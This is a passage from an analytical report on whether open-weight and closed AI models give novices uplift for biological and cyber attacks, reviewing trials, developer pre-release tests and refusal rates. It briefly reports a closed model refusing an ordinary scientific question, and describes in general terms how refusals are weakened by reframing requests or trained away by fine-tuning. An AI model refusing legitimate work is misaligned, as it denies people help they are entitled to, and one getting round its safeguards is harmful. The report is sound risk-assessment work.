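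The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure comes from participants' written comments, and the suggested topics for those comments did not include safeguards. Someone who got around a refusal might not have mentioned it. The analysis of the comments was also imprecise, since it recorded a refusal by a language model for 22% of participants in the control condition, who were not supposed to use one. Finally, the tasks were test questions with legitimate uses, so they were less likely to trigger refusals than the openly malicious requests at the MIT hackathon.

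If the finding is right, though, closed models' safeguards did little to hinder novices in mid-2025, which weakens the case for singling out open-weight models at that time. Some closed models have since become harder to jailbreak, so an open model of the same ability might add more to misuse today.

### A large trial that found no material uplift in biology

A large trial in 2026 found little uplift in biology, so better models don't fully explain the move from null results to large gains. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. Ninety of them first made a plan using only the internet, and 49 made one with an unnamed frontier model that Amazon had not yet released. Half of the internet-only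 group returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. The experts who scored the plans did not know which ones had involved AI.

Amazon set a high bar for what it called material uplift. The model had to raise scores on at least one measure of quality by 10% or more of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an existing one. Both gains had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The model met this standard only for radiological attacks, and Amazon reports that it no longer did so after further safety work. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little for existing ones would not have met it. So the finding of "no material uplift" in biology does not mean that the groups did equally well.

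The experts also disagreed about how dangerous the model-assisted biology plans were. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and experts in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which was below its 4% threshold. The higher figure, or the average of the two, would have exceeded it. Both figures are for plans made with the model, with no control group for comparison, so neither shows how much the model contributed.

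Amazon's model may have been less helpful than Claude Opus 4, or may have refused more often. The different tasks, participants and scoring rules could also explain the gap. The Amazon trial's groups were several times larger than Anthropic's, which gave it a better chance of detecting a modest effect in biology, but its strict rule for declaring an effect offset some of that advantage.

### Which studies had an open model and which had the control

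| Study | Open-weight model | Internet-only control | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | In one of two versions |
| Mouton and colleagues (2024) | Models not named | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial (2024) | No | Yes | For experts only |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 trials (2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | No, among the models named | Yes | No |
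| Gupta and colleagues (2026) | Model not named | Yes | Not stated |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | Yes, two | No | Not stated |

None of the studies in the table is known to have had both an open-weight model and an internet-only control, although Meta's 2024 test of Llama 3 for chemical and biological risks had both. The most recent study, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared two open-weight models. The AI developer Reflection ran it to decide whether releasing its model Beam would add to the risk from models already available. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. Ten could use only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

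The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten people using Kimi and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no group working without a model. It does suggest that most novices made no progress in five hours with either model. But the person who scored 56 may matter more to the risk than the nine others in that group, and nobody knows whether that person would have done as well with a search engine.

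Beam's lower score also doesn't show that it would be less useful to an attacker. Part of the difference between the groups could come from Beam's refusals, which a user could train away, and part could be chance. On a separate test of about 400 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 65%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. The two scored almost the same on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, at 61% and 60%.

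The knowledge scores also indicate how far the results for closed models apply to open ones. The closed models that Zhang and colleagues tested in their 2025 study averaged 41% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test without human help. In 2026, Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on a later, text-only version, and they scored between 48% and 61%. The questions were not identical, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, open-weight models now seem to have at least as much of this knowledge as the closed models that helped novices outperform experts. They probably wouldn't give novices much less help on the same tasks, although none of these studies measured that.

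## Biology: novices in a real laboratory

Making a virus requires working with living cells and tiny volumes of liquid, and unskilled people can fail even with correct instructions. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with this laboratory work. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports the results. According to Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial was the largest and longest in-person randomized trial of AI in biology.

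### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biology-related fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took four hours of general training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

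Participants worked on harmless stand-ins for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself. Participants also practiced precise pipetting as a warm-up and measured RNA in a separate task.

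Staff taught the participants safety but no techniques. For each task, participants got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant. They had to find their own instructions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

People in the model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. All the models were closed, but they ran without the safety classifiers that filter requests and answers. For the control group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in this group reported occasionally using AI anyway, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

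### Few people finished, with or without a model

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The researchers had chosen this as their main outcome in advance, and it gives no sign that models helped. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks:

| Share who succeeded | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
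| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

So few people completed the core tasks that luck could have decided which group did better. Two more finishers in the model group would have put it ahead. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

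The result is still informative because many people had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would finish, compared with 12% of those without. The trial's confidence interval for the difference was about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the predicted 15-point gain. In an essay for METR, one of the trial's senior authors says several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing the results.

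Cell culture is the only task where the benefit might be statistically significant, depending on who is included in the analysis. When people who dropped out or missed too many sessions are counted as failures, 68.8% of the 153 participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of significance at the usual 0.05 cutoff (P = 0.059). Excluding those 25 people leaves 64 in each group, with success rates of 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025).

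The second analysis may better reflect what a persistent person could achieve, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers had planned to rely mainly on the full set of participants. Both P-values come from one-sided tests, which looked only for a benefit from models. Standard two-sided tests would roughly double them. The researchers also did not correct for testing four tasks. The Bonferroni method would have required a P-value below 0.0125, which neither result met. Models may well have helped people grow cells, but this trial does not firmly establish that they did.

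### Further and faster, but rarely to the end

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range. They put the chance of any benefit at about 86%.

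The researchers settled on this analysis after seeing the data, so its result deserves less weight than that of a planned analysis. However, they chose the version that best predicted data not used to fit it, and the other versions gave similar overall estimates. A modest benefit is therefore a reasonable best guess for mid-2025, although the interval also includes no benefit.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of the cloning task. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In a separate analysis of the furthest step each person reached, the estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. In cell culture,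 people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

Someone planning an attack may have more than eight weeks, so a novice who gets further with AI in that time could eventually finish. But people with only a search engine might catch up if they also had extra months. An eight-week trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

How participants used the models may explain part of the result. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photo of struggling cells might have helped a model find the problem. Heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, and those without them increasingly believed that this put them at a disadvantage.

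### Bad advice before the hands-on step

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and from RAND published a closer study of the cloning task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They compared participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. Before doing any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. They did this step entirely on a computer, so a language model should have been especially useful.

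In the original analysis, 60 people in the model group ordered materials and 56 of them ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids. Most people seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a combination that could not work, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who reached the hands-on step with a workable choice, 12 succeeded. Their success rate was 41%, compared with the 21% that the original figures implied.

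If all 60 had made a workable choice and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This figure is optimistic because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. Cloning was also only one of the three core tasks, so a big improvement there would not necessarily have led many more people to finish overall.

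The researchers attribute part of the problem to the models, which often gave wrong advice and responded poorly to badly worded questions. They report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely for the cloning task, but the evidence about 2026 models comes from tests of their advice, and better advice will help only if novices follow it correctly and can complete the later steps.

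### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found results in the same direction. It recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to get harmless bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. The work took three days, and each person could try twice.

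| People who succeeded, out of five | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Made proinsulin, as laboratory analysis confirmed | 3 | 2 |

Only four of the ten participants finished on their first attempt, and chance alone would put at least three of those four in the model group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap by the second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small to produce statistically significant results. They argue that studies like theirs should focus on how models help or mislead people and treat significance testing as secondary.

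In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Even for simple work, a model's general knowledge may not match the specific equipment being used.

### Can a model put laboratory skill into words?

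Some people took the Active Site result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words and usually comes from practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The disagreement matters because better models could fix bad advice fairly quickly, but the need for a skill that comes only from practice would protect against misuse for much longer.

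*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, traces the scientific version of the idea to Michael Polanyi, who argued that research relies on learned practices and unwritten standards as well as explicit methods. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera applies the idea to biological weapons. She argues that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and trained senses, which people develop by working beside a mentor. Written protocols also leave gaps, because equipment, materials and even water differ between laboratories.

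In a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey reject the idea that the need for tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. They divide tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can explain many of them in words. Their main historical example is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training, relied heavily on the internet, and solved problems as they came up. His case shows what a determined person can learn alone, but not how often such people fail, and making explosives takes different skills from keeping cells alive.

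To test their argument, Brent and McKelvey questioned the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons." This is one of the few comparisons to include an open-weight model, and it suggests that Llama could explain the work about as well as closed models of the time. However, nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory, and the test did not include a comparison group using only the internet.

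The trial supports part of their argument. The researchers had expected novices to struggle with cell culture, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group succeeded without one, so a mentor is evidently less essential for that task than many people assumed. The internet accounts for most of this success, though, and the popularity of YouTube suggests that novices learned more from watching someone than from reading a model's explanation.

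The cloning results make the dispute harder to settle. Many participants failed because they made a wrong choice at a computer, which weakens the argument that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But the choice depended on explicit knowledge that a model should be able to supply, and models newer than the three in the RAND paper often got it wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that novices often cannot ask precise questions or reject bad answers, as someone who understands the subject can. Of the 29 people who made a workable choice, 17 still failed, perhaps because they lacked practical skill, ran out of time or received more bad advice.

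Brent and McKelvey therefore overstated what models could already do, at least for novices. Even with better models than theirs and a laboratory and materials provided, only about 5% of people completed a simplified, harmless version of the work in eight weeks. Brent and McKelvey's warning against relying on tacit knowledge as a permanent defense is better supported, because some failures that seemed to come from missing skill came from bad advice.

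### From closed models to open ones

Neither laboratory study included an open-weight model. The main trial comes fairly close, because its closed models ran without safety classifiers, much as a downloaded model would. However, switching off a classifier does not remove the refusals trained into a model, although harmless tasks give a model little reason to refuse. Someone with a downloaded model could also retrain it on biology, which nobody did here. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

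Like Anthropic's planning trials, this one had no group using the same models with all their normal safeguards. Safeguards might have made little difference on such harmless tasks, but they would matter more for a dangerous virus, and so would the option of using a model without them.

Open-weight models in mid-2025 were generally weaker than the models in the trial, so they probably gave novices no more than the same modest help. That reasoning no longer works for late 2026, because open-weight models appear to have caught up with the trial's models in knowledge of biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test from September 2026 in which a researcher asked several models about a legitimate laboratory method and an expert in the subject graded the answers. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at their highest effort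 setting. At a lower setting, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

One question and one grader are not enough to establish which model is best at biology. But the refusal illustrates how an open-weight model can provide help that an equally capable closed model withholds. It also shows that strict safeguards can block legitimate requests, since the person asking had an ordinary scientific reason.

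The timing of trials is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. In an essay for METR, the senior author proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. The essay notes that this plan depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, so it does not work for releases that nobody can reverse. A trial of a closed model could still warn developers before they release open weights of similar ability, but only if the results arrive in time. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February.

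By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, open or closed. There also seems to be no such trial with experienced biologists, who would be better at spotting bad advice and might need help with only one or two difficult steps. According to the METR essay, trials with experts would probably be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and their success is harder to define. Active Site plans to repeat its study as models and users improve. The first study cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so giving participants an open-weight model as well would be fairly simple, but measuring that model's effect separately would require another group of participants.

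## Tests that developers run before releasing weights

Developers usually have to decide whether to publish a model's weights long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial with it. Most developers that test for biological and cyber misuse give the model tasks directly and compare its scores with other models' scores. Meta and Reflection also ran trials with people. The companies have generally concluded that their models would add little to what attackers already had. The credibility of these conclusions depends on which comparison the companies chose, whether they tested the model with its refusals removed, and how much of their data they published.

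### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

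Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and the chance of avoiding detection. To reduce individual bias, they used a Delphi process, in which experts typically rate separately, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. Meta combined the results into one score per plan. It found no significant uplift overall, or when it looked separately at each size of Llama 3 and at chemical and biological scenarios. It judged that releasing the models carried a low risk.

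This was a good design, and few trials since have compared people who had an open-weight model with people who had only the internet. But Meta did not publish the number of teams, their scores or any confidence intervals. It said a power analysis, which estimates how many participants a trial needs, had shown the sample to be large enough, without saying how large an effect the trial was meant to detect.

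A trial's ability to detect a difference depends heavily on the number of teams. With 10 teams in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is more than the typical spread of scores within a group. With 50 teams in each, it could detect a difference less than half that size. The separate results for each model and type of weapon rest on fewer teams, so they are weaker still. Meta is unlikely to have left out the number of teams because it was too sensitive, since the same paper reports that 62 people took part in its hacking trial.

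Meta also did not say whether the teams used a version of Llama 3 that could refuse requests. If it did refuse some, the trial would understate how much a version modified not to refuse could have helped them.

Meta published less about Llama 4 in 2025. In a passage of the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company documents, Meta lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among the priorities of its red-team exercises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' testing, reports minimal details and no quantitative results in what appears to be the same card.

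### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. They tried to find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss-120b into, assuming the attacker had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

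The team first trained the model until it almost never refused, which did little harm to its general abilities. The team then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve hacking puzzles.

Testing only the released version of a model can miss capabilities that its refusals hide. On a set of long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored higher than the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

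OpenAI compared the retrained model with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
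| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

OpenAI's summary of these results was that the retrained model underperformed o3. That is a fair description of the company's own tests, but the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. In simulated networks where an attacker must complete a series of steps, every model failed unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon. More hacking practice was unlikely to fix those weaknesses, though later models have improved on them a lot.

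Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights. The company relied partly on a comparison with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI reasoned that gpt-oss, which was slightly weaker than o3, should also fall below that threshold.

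That argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. Zhang and colleagues later found that novices with access to several models, including o3, outscored experts on tests of practical virology. A model weaker than o3 can therefore still provide a lot of uplift, at least on written tasks. OpenAI's models were also close to the High threshold. In July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had started treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

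OpenAI also ran the biology comparison against a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get through jailbreaking. If the safeguards on the public version of o3 worked well, the comparison understates what attackers gained from the release of gpt-oss, because they could not have got the same answers from o3.

The comparison with other open-weight models is more convincing. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. Correcting for this would make gpt-oss look like a smaller addition. But as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a model might also appeal to attackers for reasons that test scores do not measure, such as being easier to run, easier to retrain or less likely to invent facts.

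### Code World Model and the choice of attacker

In September 2025, the month after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Meta published the weights of Code World Model, a fairly small coding model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026 version) compares it with a baseline of gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder. Code World Model performed at or below their level on chemical and biological tests. On one set of 40 hacking puzzles, it solved 10, while the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta rated the risk as "moderate" and judged that releasing the weights was unlikely to add much to it.

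The main limitation of these tests is that Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But a non-expert can download a version that someone else has modified, as Tse and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning would probably not have changed the conclusion for a small model that was no better than its rivals, but it could for a stronger one. Meta says it plans to explore fine-tuning in future tests.

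In effect, OpenAI tested for an attacker who could spend a million dollars on retraining, while Meta tested for one who could not retrain a model at all. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project separate from the novice study, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time before they start testing. This would make it easier to see when two reassuring results apply to different attackers, and harder for a company to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the scores.

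### Removing knowledge before release

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but kept the material for general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

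The removal therefore lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth, and it still outperformed Moonshot's previous model. Much of the remaining ability probably came from general skill at reading and writing code, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

OpenAI had seen even less effect from reducing biology data. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggested that if having less biology data had not hurt the model much, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back.

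Given these two results, a developer cannot assume that deleting the obvious material will remove the ability. But AISI found that filtering worked for specialized protein models, and more thorough removal might have a larger effect on language models.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." If that frontier includes closed models, the standard is permissive, because a new open-weight model could meet it while being far better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, as long as some closed model was better still. Attackers could run the downloaded model without having to get past the filters and monitoring they would face with the closed one.

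### What outside testers found

Some developers say little about misuse when they release a model, so outsiders have to test it themselves. Z.ai reported no results from tests of safeguards or hacking ability for GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran its own tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. It left the model's refusals in place, so the results show how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts alone.

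The gap in general scientific knowledge was smaller. On science olympiad questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, while the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 79%. This fits the idea that open-weight models differ from closed ones more in which questions they refuse than in scientific knowledge, although olympiad questions are a poor test of practical laboratory skill.

SecureBio's tests are closer to the kind of biology that matters for misuse. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Reflection later ran three of the same tests on 13 open-weight models, including its own Beam, as it describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report*:

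| SecureBio test | Expert reference score | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Differences of a few points mean little here, because SecureBio and Reflection ran the tests separately and may not have used identical questions or settings. Picking the best of 13 models for each test also biases the comparison in favor of open-weight models. Even so, by November 2026 the best open-weight models scored close to a leading closed model from April, and all of them scored well above the expert reference scores.

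The closed models' scores also apply only when the models answer. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Someone who wanted this information would learn more from an open-weight model that is right 60% of the time than from a more accurate model that refuses.

However, SecureBio's biologists could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals by describing a request as harmless, and some refusals still contained part of the answer. They tested the model with its filters off, and it might have revealed less with them on.

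Government testers have also run cyber evaluations of Kimi K3, TechInformed reported. Outside tests like these usually happen after the weights are public, so they can inform the next release but cannot stop the release of the model being tested.

### Can a company judge its own model?

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in releasing it. The developer also chooses the tests, the models for comparison and the level of risk it will accept. Its interest in release can affect the outcome even if it falsifies nothing, because some reasonable ways to set up a test are more likely than others to favor release.

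OpenAI responded to this concern by asking outsiders to review its gpt-oss study. It says it asked for reviews because the fine-tuning took too many resources for outsiders to repeat. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which ruled out a long trial with people.

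This kind of review is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it is not an independent test, because the reviewers relied on the company's own training runs. Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, anyone with enough money could repeat the study on almost the same model, which outsiders can do with a closed model only if its developer cooperates.

The published tests are also a biased sample, regardless of anyone's motives. A company that finds a model too dangerous may keep the weights private and never publish the test, so the studies that accompany releases are mostly reassuring. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models in general are safe, though each study still provides evidence about the model it tested.

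Developers have better reasons to withhold some kinds of data than other kinds. Publishing dangerous questions with correct answers, or a detailed recipe for malicious fine-tuning, could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms for this reason, and did not release the retrained models. But publishing the number of teams in Meta's trial or the width of a confidence interval would not help an attacker.

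Reflection published every participant's score from its trial, so readers can see that one person earned most of the Kimi group's points. Meta's trial may have been much better, but readers have to take its conclusion on trust.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The most important objection to these tests, even careful and honest ones, is that each released model becomes part of the standard for later ones. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Meta then compared Code World Model with gpt-oss, and Reflection compared Beam with gpt-oss, Kimi K3 and ten others. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* includes a formal step in which the company identifies comparable models to use as a reference class.

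Beam scored well above the expert reference on all four SecureBio knowledge tests that Reflection used. Reflection still rated its biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models, because other open-weight models had also beaten the experts. Since the rating is relative, Beam could have been twice as capable and kept the same rating if those models had also been twice as capable.

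Under this system, the least cautious developer can set the standard for everyone. Once a company releases a highly capable model without testing it, more careful companies can truthfully say that their own models add little misuse risk.

Developers have a good reply for any single release. Keeping Beam private would not have stopped anyone from using Kimi K3, but it would have denied researchers a model they could inspect and try to break. Reflection gives this kind of research as a reason for publishing weights.

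Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI still accept the objection. They say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach High or even critical levels in small steps. They also think small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

A fixed limit would solve the problem in theory, but it becomes hard to defend once another company has released a model above it. A developer that keeps to the limit then gives up the benefits of release and prevents very little harm. A fixed limit therefore works best if developers agree on it, or governments impose it, before anyone has exceeded it.

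A simpler option that needs no agreement is for companies to report both how much a model adds to the latest open-weight models and how much it adds to a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with only the internet. The second figure would show the total increase even if each release added little. Meta's 2024 trial had the right control group for measuring it, but Reflection's 2026 trial did not.

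## Cyberattacks: help for people, and the gap between open and closed models

Hacking is easier to study than biological weapons because researchers can build a practice network and let people or models break into it. The results need less interpretation than a written plan or an experiment with a harmless stand-in for a virus. A model that can run commands on a computer can also carry out an attack itself, so researchers have measured how far models get on their own, in addition to running trials of people with and without a model, as in biology. Most comparisons between open-weight and closed models come from tests of models working alone.

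### Meta's hacking trial

*CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes a trial that Meta ran with Llama 3 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts.

Everyone first had an hour for a simulated break-in, with search engines but no language model. They then had an hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty, with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining greater control of a machine, and how long each phase took.

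| Change when using Llama 3 405B | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s shorter | 1 min 44 s shorter |

Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift for either group. No novice finished every phase of either challenge. Novices said the model reduced their mental effort. Experts had mixed opinions, and one was glad the AI was "as bad as I am" at the challenges.

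The main weakness of the trial is that everyone used search engines first and the model second. Comparing people with themselves is a sensible way to get more out of 62 volunteers, because differences in skill between two groups no longer matter. But with a fixed order, the effect of the model can't be separated from anything else that changed between the first hour and the second. People could reuse techniques they had learned in the first hour, which would make the model look better than it was. Some may have had to rush because the session ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have a full record, both of which would make the model look worse.

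If practice alone would have led novices to complete 10% more phases, for example, the model's contribution was about 11%, not 22%. If time pressure alone would have led them to complete 10% fewer, the model's contribution was closer to 36%. Nobody can separate these effects afterward. Meta could have largely avoided the problem by having half the volunteers start with the model, so that practice and tiredness affected both conditions about equally.

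Experts had less to learn from a first challenge, and their results barely changed. This is consistent with practice explaining part of the novices' gain, but also with the model being good enough to help novices but not experts. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, so it is better evidence that Llama 3 405B did not greatly improve people's hacking than that it gave them no help.

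### Simulated phishing

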